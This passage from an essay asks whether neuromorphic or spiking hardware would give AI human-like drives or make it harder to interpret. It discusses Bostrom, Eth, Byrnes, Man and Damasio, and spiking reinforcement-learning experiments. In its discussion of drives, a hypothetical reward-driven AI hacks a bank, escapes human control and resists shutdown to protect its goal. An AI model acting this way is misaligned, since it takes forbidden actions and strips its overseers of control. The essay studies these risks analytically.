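| Hala Point, Sandia | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | Physics and other scientific computing, new AI algorithms |
| SpiNNaker 2, Sandia | 175 million neurons | Heat flow and similar calculations |
| SpiNNaker 2, Dresden | Up to 5 billion neurons | Brain simulation, energy-efficient AI |
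| SpiNNaker 2, Leipzig | About 650,000 processor cores | Drug discovery |

SpiNNaker is the neuromorphic machine most clearly built for neuroscience. According to the University of Manchester's *SpiNNaker*, it can simulate spiking networks on the scale of a mouse brain in real time, and the university has lent or sold about 100 smaller versions to other laboratories.

Hala Point packs 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, received it in 2024. Intel calls it a research prototype and compares its number of neurons to that of an owl's brain, but adds that it isn't intended for modelling brains. The comparison overstates the similarity, because at full capacity the machine has about 111 synapses per neuron, while the cortical microcircuit has about 3,900. At 3,900 synapses per neuron, Hala Point would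 have enough synapses for only 33 million neurons.

Intel's main efficiency figure for Hala Point comes from a conventional deep network with 14,784 layers. Engineers adapted it by removing 90% of its connections and having its neurons send mainly changes in their values. The input was random noise, which gave the network nothing to recognise, so the test measured only the hardware.

In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard mentions physics calculations, device design and climate models as possible uses. His colleague Brad Aimone also hopes to find better AI algorithms. The laboratory's most brain-like project so far is probably the fruit fly simulation described earlier, which needs about a hundredth of Hala Point's chips.

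Sandia's SpiNNaker 2 machine was first used to model heat flow, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*. The method is a random walk, in which a program moves many imaginary particles at random. Suppose 1,000 particles start in the middle of a rod and each moves one place left or right at every step. After two steps, about 250 will be two places to the left, 500 will be back in the middle, and 250 will be two places to the right. The particles spread out as heat does. Each move is a small, separate event, which suits a machine made of many small processors, but the calculation doesn't resemble thinking.

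The Leipzig machine began operating in October 2025 with about four million euros of funding, as *Supercomputer boosts AI research* reports. *Drug Discovery on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Supercomputer* describes the project behind it, which uses neural networks to pick out promising molecules from large databases. SpiNNcloud, the company that sells these systems, lists optimisation among its customers' other uses. For example, a spiking network can schedule exams by using one neuron for each possible pairing of an exam and a slot. Neurons for conflicting choices suppress each other, and those that keep firing form a workable timetable.

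Manchester, Sandia and Dresden have each described a machine of theirs as the largest of its kind. These claims are hard to compare because a machine's neuron count depends on how many neurons are assigned to each core. Sandia's SpiNNaker 2 has 24 boards with 48 chips each, and NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025) gives 152 cores per chip. That makes about 175,000 cores, so the figure of 175 million neurons assumes 1,000 per core. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) reports a system with 650,000 cores, which would hold 650 million neurons on the same assumption. These figures are estimates of how many simple neurons would fit on the machines, not the sizes of trained networks.

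Commercial interest is mostly in much smaller devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Energy Efficient Computing* expects the main market to be edge computing, which means processing data on or near the device that collects it, such as a health monitor or a car. Event-driven cameras suit this well because each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. In an empty corridor, nearly all the pixels send nothing until somebody walks in. Researchers at the University of Manchester work on these sensors and on processors placed right beside them.

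### Where people build brain-inspired AI

Several groups want to copy the brain's algorithms, and those that disclose their hardware mostly use conventional computers. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, models its system on the repeated columns of the cortex and publishes it as Python code for conventional computers. SpikingBrain and the Spike-driven Large Language Model are spiking networks trained on GPUs.

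Intel makes the Loihi chip, but its latest brain-inspired project starts with algorithms. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Echo Neural Technologies, a company founded by the neurosurgeon Eddie Chang, to train speech-processing algorithms directly on human brain activity, according to El Financiero's *Intel quiere el ‘santo grial’ de la computación* (2026). The remarks quoted there don't specify which chips will do the training. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the findings could become the basis for more efficient AI computers, so any brain-like hardware would come after the algorithms.

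Unconventional AI, a start-up founded in 2025, begins with the hardware. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that natural learning systems use the physics of their own material instead of calculating with numbers. He wants silicon circuits to do the same. The company says it aims to cut AI's energy use by a factor of 1,000 (최, 2026, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*). A machine could meet that goal without human-like motives.

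### The hardware lottery

This doesn't show that conventional computers are the best machines for brain-like algorithms, because researchers use the machines they have, and those machines affect which ideas look promising. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

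Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

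GPUs may have held back other ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips optimised for matrix multiplication. She also cites the brain's local learning as a sign that deep networks may not be the only way forward.

Suppose a brain-like algorithm and a conventional one learn equally well from the same number of training examples, but a GPU runs the conventional one 50 times faster. If the conventional algorithm finishes training in a week, the brain-like one has processed only 2% of the examples by then. A researcher who compared them at that point would probably drop the brain-like algorithm, even though its only flaw was that it ran slowly on a GPU.

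Hooker admits that such cases are hard to prove, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. An algorithm that runs badly on GPUs might also do badly on other hardware, and plenty of ideas have failed because they were bad.

The lottery could also favour brain-like AI. If spiking chips became cheap and easy to program, researchers could afford more experiments with sparse activity, local learning rules and networks that keep a running internal state. Some might find brain-like methods that GPU users had overlooked. I think this is the most plausible route from a brain-like substrate to a brain-like mind, because it depends on which experiments researchers can afford and doesn't require the chip to change what a given algorithm learns.

 

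Developing a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million when Hooker wrote, and she lists neuromorphic computing among the directions that are hard to fund because they don't pay off quickly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could entrench those networks further.

Makers of neuromorphic chips are also adapting their products to mainstream AI. In a talk reported in IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), Paul Detterer, an engineer at the Belgian research institute imec, said that imec's early spiking chips were very efficient but had few applications, so its newer ones combine spiking principles with more general AI. SpiNNaker 2 has circuits that speed up both spiking and conventional networks. As these chips get better at running ordinary deep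 learning, their users have less reason to try anything else.

### What would confirm the indirect route

The clearest sign would be that researchers adopted brain-like algorithms after spiking chips became cheap, and did so more often in laboratories that had the chips than in similar ones that didn't. Someone might be able to test this roughly by comparing the later work of laboratories that received one of the smaller SpiNNaker machines with that of laboratories that wanted one but didn't get it. The evidence would be stronger if a leading AI company trained a major model with local learning rules and gave the chip as its reason.

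Even then, cause and effect could be hard to separate. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers also influence hardware design, and recommends that they develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available. People who train spiking networks on GPUs today may be doing that. Their work shows that researchers can be interested in spiking networks without having a spiking chip, but the prospect of one may be part of the attraction.

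Which features of the brain people copied would also matter for safety. A boom in networks whose neurons rarely fire would save electricity, but we could infer little from it about whether anyone was building AI with human-like drives.

The lack of such evidence so far is only weak evidence against the route. Aimone says that researchers have long had to think about small neuromorphic algorithms because the hardware is new, and Vineyard says that running these algorithms on conventional machines makes them less efficient. Someone who judged neural networks in 1995 by their uses at the time would have badly underestimated them. Current use is a good guide to where people are building brain-inspired AI now, but a much poorer guide to where they will build it once the tools and funding change.

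### Would the first AGI chip use spikes?

Byrnes wrote that he saw no sign that neuromorphic hardware would be relevant to AGI, and that most people working on it seemed to focus on low-power sensors. In a comment below one of Byrnes's posts, Jon Garcia agreed that AGI doesn't require such hardware and that the first version would probably run as software on general-purpose machines. But he expected developers would eventually have to move it to event-driven chips to make it affordable at scale, especially for robots with brain-sized computers.

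Byrnes replied that electricity costs wouldn't be prohibitive, for the reason given earlier. He also raised the possibility that the algorithms behind human intelligence don't suit spikes, and that brains evolved spiking neurons because nothing else was available. A fast processor can perform many steps in sequence, which slow neurons can't, so engineers may find shortcuts that no brain could use.

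He did expect developers to build specialised chips for AGI quickly, but with a clock and ordinary digital circuits. He gave a probability of under 10% that the first specialised chip able to run human-level AGI would be based on spikes, though he wasn't comfortable going below 1% and said the estimate wasn't based on much. Garcia thought it was too early to rule out neuromorphic hardware, but accepted that the first neuromorphic AGI might use analog chips without spikes and would probably arrive well after the first AGI in software. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens later.

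Developments since then have mostly supported Byrnes's view. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that run a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). These chips keep a lot of memory beside their computing circuits, as neuromorphic chips do, but they don't use spikes. It seems engineers can adopt one of the brain's ways of saving energy without the others. Intel's main AI products are a server processor, a GPU and a laptop chip, according to Network World's *Intel unwraps three-pronged architecture strategy to go after agentic AI* (2026).

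Garcia's argument about energy has also gained support. Rao says that within five years the industry has gone from measuring data centres by floor area or number of GPUs to measuring them in megawatts and gigawatts. Investors put $475 million into his company's first funding round. Robots may add to the demand for electricity. *WRC2026* (魏, 2026) reports that Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked at a 2026 robotics conference whether the world could supply enough electricity for 1 billion to 10 billion humanoid robots that relied on today's methods of computing. The same article describes brain-inspired computing as entering robots through perception and low-level control, which is still a long way from running their higher reasoning.

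Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, which would be ready between 2036 and 2041. Garcia's prediction could still be right, since he expected neuromorphic AGI to come late. But if somebody builds a specialised chip for human-level AGI before then, it will more likely be a digital one of the kind Byrnes described.

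## Whether a spiking substrate would give AI human-like drives

If Garcia is right and someone eventually runs human-level AGI on a spiking chip, people would want to know what goals the machine had and whether its spikes influenced them. Writers on AI safety have discussed the motives of "neuromorphic" AI for over a decade, so this section starts with their arguments.

### The risk of a half-copied brain

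In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people might build neuromorphic AI by learning enough of the brain's basic principles to adapt them for computers, without getting all the biological details right. Researchers already know that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement and handles perception in a hierarchy, and a few more discoveries might be enough.

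Bostrom compared the neuromorphic approach to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He would prefer programmers to work from first principles, because they would then have to understand what they were building.

His book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, ranks neuromorphic AI as riskier than either AI designed from scratch or whole brain emulation, as does the LessWrong entry quoted earlier. But Bostrom didn't think emulation was clearly safe. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he pointed out that humans are often not very nice, and he thought an emulation might be good enough to do paid work but too crude to keep human values. He also thought attempts at emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first.

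Hardware matters in Bostrom's argument because with more computing power, people can build machine intelligence by brute force and with less understanding. A neuromorphic chip that made computation cheaper would add to this danger, but so would a cheaper GPU, since the argument doesn't depend on spikes.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, turned Bostrom's ranking into a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. The curve is J-shaped, with neuromorphic AGI in the dip. Safety first falls as similarity increases, because the design gets messier and harder to align with chosen values, then rises because a design very close to a human brain also contains values such as compassion.

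Eth is more optimistic than Bostrom about brain emulation. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and small copying errors might not matter much because brains tolerate small disturbances. Eth therefore favours research on tiny probes that could measure activity inside synapses in a living brain. Emulation needs that kind of detail, while neuromorphic AGI depends more on general concepts.

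The curve illustrates an argument and doesn't plot data. It doesn't involve special chips. Eth defines neuromorphic AGI as intelligence that borrows key features of the brain's architecture, and lists neuroscience and computing hardware as its main requirements.

Jilk and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017. They argued that if engineers copied the essential computations of human thought, people could sensibly predict the result's behaviour by thinking about human beings, which would be a mistake with other kinds of AGI. They suggested that a system may need basic social drives to develop human-level abilities, and that these drives could also steer it towards friendliness. In that case, Eth's dip might be less dangerous than it looks, because a copy that lacked social drives would also lack much of the intelligence. But Jilk and colleagues were also writing about designs, and they counted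 Google DeepMind's deep learning as neuromorphic even though it runs on conventional chips.

Bostrom, Eth and Jilk's group therefore disagree about whether engineers could copy the brain's intelligence without its social drives, a question that chips can't settle. Byrnes argues in detail that engineers could do this.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes defines brain-like AGI by its algorithmic ingredients. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he explains that such an AGI would do the same intelligent things as people, for the same underlying reasons, whether researchers copied the ingredients from the brain or reinvented them. It needn't have spiking neurons, simulate them or be conscious.

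He expects developers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can. Some highly intelligent people have never had a sense of smell, and some people hold down jobs without a cerebellum or with only one hemisphere. He sees substantial overlap between brain-like AGI and the existing method of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which a model predicts what will happen, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow.

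In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The parts that do make up the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum and takes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Its adjustable parameters, probably the strengths of synapses, start out random, so at first it produces useless outputs such as twitches.

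Experience gradually builds a model of the world. The visual cortex finds patterns in what the eyes detect, then patterns among those patterns. A child who has seen enough dogs ends up with neurons that respond to dogs, although no gene contains the concept of a dog. The model also makes planning possible, because it can predict the results of actions a person is only considering.

The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes particular results worth pursuing, which a model of the world does not do. Byrnes compares its contents to the rules in tax software, which specify what to do in each case. When the body is short of food, for example, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, slows growth and reduces sensitivity to pain.

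Some of its rules don't involve learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a growing dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex couldn't do this job. It may learn to recognise birds, but genes don't determine which of its neurons will do so and therefore can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks this is why each subsystem has its own machinery for sight, taste and smell.

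On this account, a squirrel and a person may have roughly similar learning algorithms and still want very different things. The squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, while the person's might reward high social status. Byrnes says this is oversimplified. But in AI, too, one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on its rewards and data.

The rewards differ from a person's conscious goals. For example, the steering subsystem doesn't represent debt, so it can't directly reward anybody for getting out of it. That goal has to come from the learning subsystem, which might learn that debt leads to hunger or to losing other people's respect.

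If Byrnes is even roughly right, spikes are a poor candidate for the source of human drives. Both subsystems use spiking neurons, and so do squirrels, whose drives differ from ours. People with sharply different drives also have the same kinds of brain cell. Many of the steering subsystem's signals are chemical. It releases hormones, and Byrnes's example for hunger is a group of neurons named after two signalling molecules, NPY and AgRP. Chirimuuta pointed out that spiking chips leave out such chemistry.

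### Which drives would developers include?

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need some drives simply to become intelligent. Curiosity is the most likely one, because a system that knows nothing about the world has no other reason to explore it. Later, it could seek information because it had learned that this is useful. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a tendency to pay attention to people, language or technology. Newborn babies seem to have one for faces and speech.

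He thinks most human drives don't belong on this list. The excluded drives include hunger, awe, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can understand science, language and other people, and make elaborate plans. They can also answer questions about what is ethical, but the answers don't motivate them. An AI that could do everything such a person can would count as AGI.

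Developers can also invent drives that no animal has had. For example, a programmer asked to build an AI that increases a company's bank balance would naturally write a reward that goes up with the balance. Byrnes expects this to work well until the AI becomes clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. The AI might also try to escape human control, since people could otherwise stop it from increasing the balance.

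He concludes that brain-like AGI will by default have "radically nonhuman motivations". Developers want impressive results, and the shortest route to them is to copy the brain's learning subsystem and add curiosity. Developers can build an AGI without knowing how the brain produces compassion, which nobody understands. Rewards like the bank balance are easy to write and work well while the AI is still weak.

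This is partly a forecast about what developers will do, so they could prove it wrong by working out how social drives operate before they build an AGI. Byrnes would like them to, but he warns that good intentions may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would make an AI do whatever its human supervisor wants.

His account also shows a weakness in Eth's curve, which treats similarity to the brain as a single quantity. A copy of the learning subsystem would resemble more than 90% of the brain by volume, yet it could lack compassion entirely, so the small part left out would matter more for safety than most of the rest.

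Jeff Hawkins of the Thousand Brains Project starts from a similar division but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a copied cortex has no more goals of its own than a map on a table does, and that human greed and self-preservation come from older parts of the brain that he isn't copying. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to stop at the cortex. A machine without goals isn't much use, so its makers will add something that gives it goals, and the danger depends on what they add. This reply seems right, and it applies equally to a neuromorphic chip that ran the learning subsystem perfectly.

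### Doubts about the division

The two subsystems resemble the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s that placed a reptilian brain under a limbic system and a neocortex, each newer than the last. Biologists have since rejected it. Early vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong, and says his account doesn't need one subsystem to be older than the other. He thinks both are ancient, and points out that even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns and to another region, which he takes to be part of the steering subsystem. This answers the objection about evolution, but it doesn't show that the division in humans is as clean as his account requires.

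A more serious doubt is whether the cortex learns from scratch. A popular alternative is that evolution works like the pretraining of a language model, so a single system starts life in a useful state and experience then adjusts it. If so, human preferences could be spread through the learning machinery, and people who copied that machinery closely might copy some of the preferences too. Byrnes thinks the evidence better fits separate pathways for learning and innate responses, and he cites a study of the worm *C. elegans* that found one of each for smell. But he says he isn't an expert on the worm and doesn't know how far its learning pathway starts from scratch.

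Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes another researcher's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions, which measure how badly a learner is doing, to train different parts of the cortex. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that innate signals guide learning. However, many specialised signals would be harder to separate from the learner than one general reward, so developers might be unable to get the cortex to work without copying a good number of them.

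The evidence from sociopaths is also limited. Byrnes himself thinks they have some social instincts, because they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. So they show that a person can be intelligent without ordinary compassion, but not that a mind could become intelligent with no social drives at all. Jilk and colleagues could still be right that some social drives are essential. But the most plausible ones, such as an interest in faces and speech, don't amount to kindness. An AI with a strong interest in people and no concern for them might be unusually good at deceiving them.

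These doubts don't make spikes more important. If Byrnes has put the boundary in the wrong place, human drives depend on more of the brain's wiring and chemistry than he thinks, and an engineer would still have to copy them on purpose.

### Spiking agents and their rewards

Experiments that train spiking networks by reinforcement provide some direct evidence about where such agents get their goals. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr, 2025) uses two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and gets a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links, and loses a point for every step until the tip reaches a certain height.

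The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action it updates the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and α sets the speed of learning. The term with "max" is the best estimate available in the next situation, s′. γ, which Arfa and colleagues set to 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the current estimate and the best next estimate are both 50, and α is 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the estimate to 50 + 0.1 × (1 + 49.95 − 50), or 50.095. A reward of −1 would lower it to 49.895.

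The team trained the networks on conventional hardware with surrogate gradients, rounded the connection strengths to 8-bit whole numbers, and moved the networks to a SpiNNaker 2 chip. The chip received each situation as randomly timed spikes over 10 or 20 time steps. It then selected the action whose output neuron had the highest voltage.

On CartPole, the agent scored the maximum of 200 on both the chip and a GPU. On Acrobot, it scored −67 on the chip and −75 on the GPU, so it finished eight steps sooner on the chip. This small lead probably doesn't mean much, because the chip version got extra tuning. The researchers had tried many firing thresholds on the chip and kept the ones that earned the most reward. The clearest difference was in energy use, which was 24 times lower on the chip for CartPole and 32 times lower for Acrobot.

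The rewards came from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks that were not designed for any particular chip. If someone changed the CartPole reward from 1 to −1 per step, the best strategy would be to drop the pole at once, because that ends the attempt and stops the losses. The same chip, with the same neurons and learning rule, would then run an agent that did the opposite of the first one.

Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, tested a harder task on conventional computers. A simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and succeeds if it collects 300 points within 1,600 steps. The points come from Gymnasium, another public collection of tasks. The team replaced the actor in an existing actor-critic method with a spiking network, but kept the two conventional critics, which estimated how good each action was. They trained ten agents with spiking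 actors and ten with conventional actors at four network sizes.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Mean score, spiking actor | Mean score, conventional actor | Successful agents, spiking | Successful agents, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 273.9 | 224.5 | 70% | 80% |
| 200 | 197.3 | 259.8 | 60% | 80% |
| 128 | 210.9 | 158.7 | 70% | 60% |
| 64 | 26.8 | 41.8 | 10% | 10% |

Each kind of actor had the higher mean score at two of the four network sizes, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two kinds perform equally well, because scores varied so much between agents, with standard deviations of about 130 to 210 points, that a test of ten agents of each kind could easily miss a true difference of 100 points. The paper calls the differences negligible and reports none above 0.18 standard deviations, but its means and standard deviations imply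 differences of up to 0.38. Network size clearly mattered more than spiking, since both kinds mostly failed with 64 neurons per layer.

Similar scores also don't prove similar behaviour. Two robots can each earn 300 points with different gaits, and spikes might well affect which gait an agent learns. That would be a difference in habits, and both robots would still walk because somebody chose to reward walking.

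Hunter and colleagues used a training method that includes a rough substitute for curiosity. It rewards the agent for varying its actions during training, so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of moving. The method's designers wrote this reward into its objective, and it applied equally to the spiking and conventional actors.

These agents are far too simple to have anything like guilt or ambition. Their rewards also came from software outside the network, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a machine's rewards came from inside the hardware. But they are a fair test of whether spiking itself produces goals, and there is no sign of that in either experiment.

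### What noise does to a preference

Spikes could still affect what a machine prefers by making its choices noisy. In a hypothetical example, a machine values one option at 0.8 and another at 0.2. For each option, it samples a neuron 100 times, and each time the neuron fires with a probability equal to the option's value. The machine then chooses the option with more spikes. On average, it counts 80 spikes for the first option and 20 for the second.

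A yes-or-no sample with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for both options. The standard deviation of the difference between the two readings is therefore

√((0.16 + 0.16) / 100) = 0.057

The true gap is 0.6, or more than 10 standard deviations, so the machine will practically never choose the wrong option.

If the values are instead 0.52 and 0.48, the standard deviation rises slightly, to 0.071, but the gap is only 0.04, or 0.57 standard deviations. The order reverses in about 29% of readings if the machine breaks ties at random. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the same gap would equal 5.7 standard deviations, and reversals would be extremely rare.

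So spiking noise matters when two options are nearly equal, and more samples can remove most of its effect. But if a designer swapped the rewards, so that the first option was worth 0.2 and the second 0.8, both the spiking machine and a noiseless GPU would switch to reliably choosing the second option.

Noise could matter more than this for two reasons. First, an error on an analog chip may be permanent. A neuron that fired 10% too often would make an option worth 0.48 look like 0.528, so the machine would choose it over one worth 0.52 however many samples it took. Second, chance errors during learning can lead to lasting habits. If an unlucky early reading makes a good option look bad, the machine may stop trying it and never correct its estimate. Two copies of the same agent could then develop different habits, much as two people may become loyal to different restaurants of about the same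 quality.

Both effects could make a machine's preferences less predictable, which is a concern for anyone testing it. But neither would make those preferences more human, because an error in a neuron's firing rate is as likely to shift them towards a bank balance as towards the people who own it.

### Machines with something to lose

All of this assumes that rewards come from a designer. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio challenge that assumption in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), which makes the best argument that the material matters. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things have an overriding goal of their own, which is to survive. They pursue it through homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, energy and other conditions that keep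 a body alive.

Man and Damasio want to build machines on the same principle. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that, in their view, a robot that could sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide the behaviour that kept it going. They propose using soft robots, whose flexible bodies can carry sensors throughout their material. A tear in such a body could matter to the robot in a way that a low score in a video game doesn't.

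Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston go further in linking intelligence to a physical body. They build on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, in which a machine's learned knowledge is tied to one device and is lost with it. They argue that intelligence of the biological kind belongs to systems that maintain their own physical integrity. This draws on Friston's free energy principle, which holds that anything that continues to exist must keep itself within a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water. If they are right, a system must maintain itself to have a mind of this kind at all, so an engineer could not build the mind first and add the desire to survive later.

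Their argument does identify something most AI systems lack. A language model has no body to maintain, and its operators can restore it from a file. But being easy to destroy isn't enough to produce a drive. A laptop that holds the only copy of a novel does nothing to protect it. Self-protection doesn't seem to be enough either, since GPUs already slow down automatically when they overheat, and few people would say they have a will to live.

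A machine's material determines what damages it, but the machine learns to avoid that damage only if its reward target is set to a safe level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip at 70°C can cool to 60°C by working more slowly. Its designer sets a target of 40°C and rewards each reduction in the distance from the target. Slowing down reduces the distance from 30 degrees to 20, so it earns a reward of 10. If the target were 70°C, slowing down would increase the distance from 0 to 10 and earn −10. The chip would then learn to stay hot, even if the heat was slowly ruining it.

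Ororbia and Friston could answer that nobody set the targets for living things. Animals whose targets were badly wrong died, and the survivors passed on better ones. In that sense the material did shape the drive, through natural selection. The same thing could happen to machines if they made varied copies of themselves and the fragile ones died out. That would be worrying, but it would depend on reproduction and selection, which spiking circuits don't provide. Programs on GPUs could evolve the same way, with file deletion taking the place of death.

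Hardware could also affect a machine's goals indirectly. Byrnes's bank-balance AI has a reason to avoid being switched off, although its reward doesn't include survival, because it can't increase the balance once it is off. If it ran on a GPU, a backup copy might take over, but its own survival would matter more to its plans if it ran on a device that nobody could copy. If it understood this, it might do more to protect itself for the same reward.

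Researchers could test these possibilities by building identical robots with bodies that wear out and running some on spiking chips and others on GPUs. Half of each group would be rewarded for keeping the body in good condition, and the other half only for an unrelated task that they could finish before the body failed. If Man and Damasio's drive comes from the objective, the robots rewarded for maintaining their bodies should do so on either kind of chip, and the others should not. If the robots on spiking chips protected their bodies without any reward for it, that would be strong evidence that the material matters.

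Even that result would be a long way from human-like drives. Bacteria also regulate themselves, and they have no compassion or sense of fairness. Human social instincts probably evolved because our ancestors depended on one another. A robot guarding its own battery has no such dependence on others. A machine that acquired only the will to survive would have the human drive its operators would least want when they needed to turn it off.

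## Whether spiking systems are easier or harder to interpret

A system can learn goals that its designers never wrote down. To find them, people would have to record the system's internal activity and work out what it means. The type of chip matters a great deal for recording that activity, but much less for understanding it.

### Recording what a chip is doing

On a GPU, a program can save every number a neural network computes. Suppose a language model has 80 layers that each produce 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. Saving them all takes about 655 kilobytes per token, or 655 megabytes for a 1,000-token reply, which fits easily on an ordinary disk. Researchers can also change one of the numbers and run the model again to see what it does differently.

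A digital spiking chip also stores its state as numbers, but has less memory for copies of them. If one core of SpiNNaker 2 runs 250 neurons and saves each neuron's voltage as a 2-byte number every millisecond, it produces 500 kilobytes a second. That would fill the core's 128 kilobytes of memory in about a quarter of a second, even if it stored nothing else, so the operators have to send the recording off the core over links that also carry spikes.

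Recording only the spikes produces much less data. If 1% of the neurons fire in each millisecond, and each spike takes 4 bytes, the same core produces 10 kilobytes a second. But this leaves out neurons that nearly fired. Operators who want the voltages too can run the network more slowly, which works in a laboratory but not in a robot that has to catch a ball. They could also repeat the run in a simulator on a GPU and record everything, if the simulator used the same arithmetic and delivered the spikes in the same order.

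Analog chips are harder to inspect because a converter has to turn their voltages and currents into numbers before anyone can analyze them. BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, so sampling one neuron's voltage every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time would take 10 million samples a second, or about 5 billion a second for all 512 neurons. Cramer and colleagues recorded voltages from this chip during training, so useful measurements are possible. But the chip has 256 synapse circuits for every neuron, and continuously measuring the current in each one would take far more converters. A simulator can't fully make up for the missing measurements because each circuit has its own manufacturing flaws.

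### Networks that nobody wired

Some experimental devices don't have a known circuit diagram. In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) considered networks of nanowires. People make these networks by placing a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, so every device is different. Electrical signals pass through the junctions where wires cross and can change how well those junctions conduct.

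The paper's hardware comparison lists about 160 million junctions for such a network. Signals enter and leave through a limited number of ports, and Rager and Webster list the shortage of working ports among the main obstacles to using these devices. On a device with 16 ports, measuring the resistance between every pair would give 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 numbers, too few to work out the states of 160 million junctions. More varied signals would provide more measurements, but strong signals would also change the junctions.

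One way to use such a network is reservoir computing, in which a conventional program makes predictions from the network's response to a signal and treats the network as a black box. Rager and Webster regard putting such an unknown structure inside an AI system as a major challenge for interpretability. They consider the objection that researchers could simulate the device on a conventional computer and study the simulation. They reply that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. The second reply is weaker, because a perfect simulation would provide a complete recording, and they don't explain why existing methods would fail on it.

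Rager and Webster also see some grounds for hope, because they expect people to train nanowire devices using an external digital computer, whose model of the device could serve as a reference for understanding it. In the LessWrong version of their paper, they said they knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level, and they recommended funding the engineers who build these devices to work on it.

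Rager and Webster think current nanowire networks are less likely to produce dangerous AI, mainly because their memory is mostly short-term. This makes it less likely that a network could keep improving itself over a long period. They say they would be more concerned if researchers gave the devices long-term memory or learned to control how the devices rewire themselves. Short-term memory also wouldn't be much of a safeguard if the device were part of a larger system, since a conventional computer could store information the nanowires lost.

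### A processor with nothing hidden

Even a perfect recording may not be enough to understand a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a processor from the family used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

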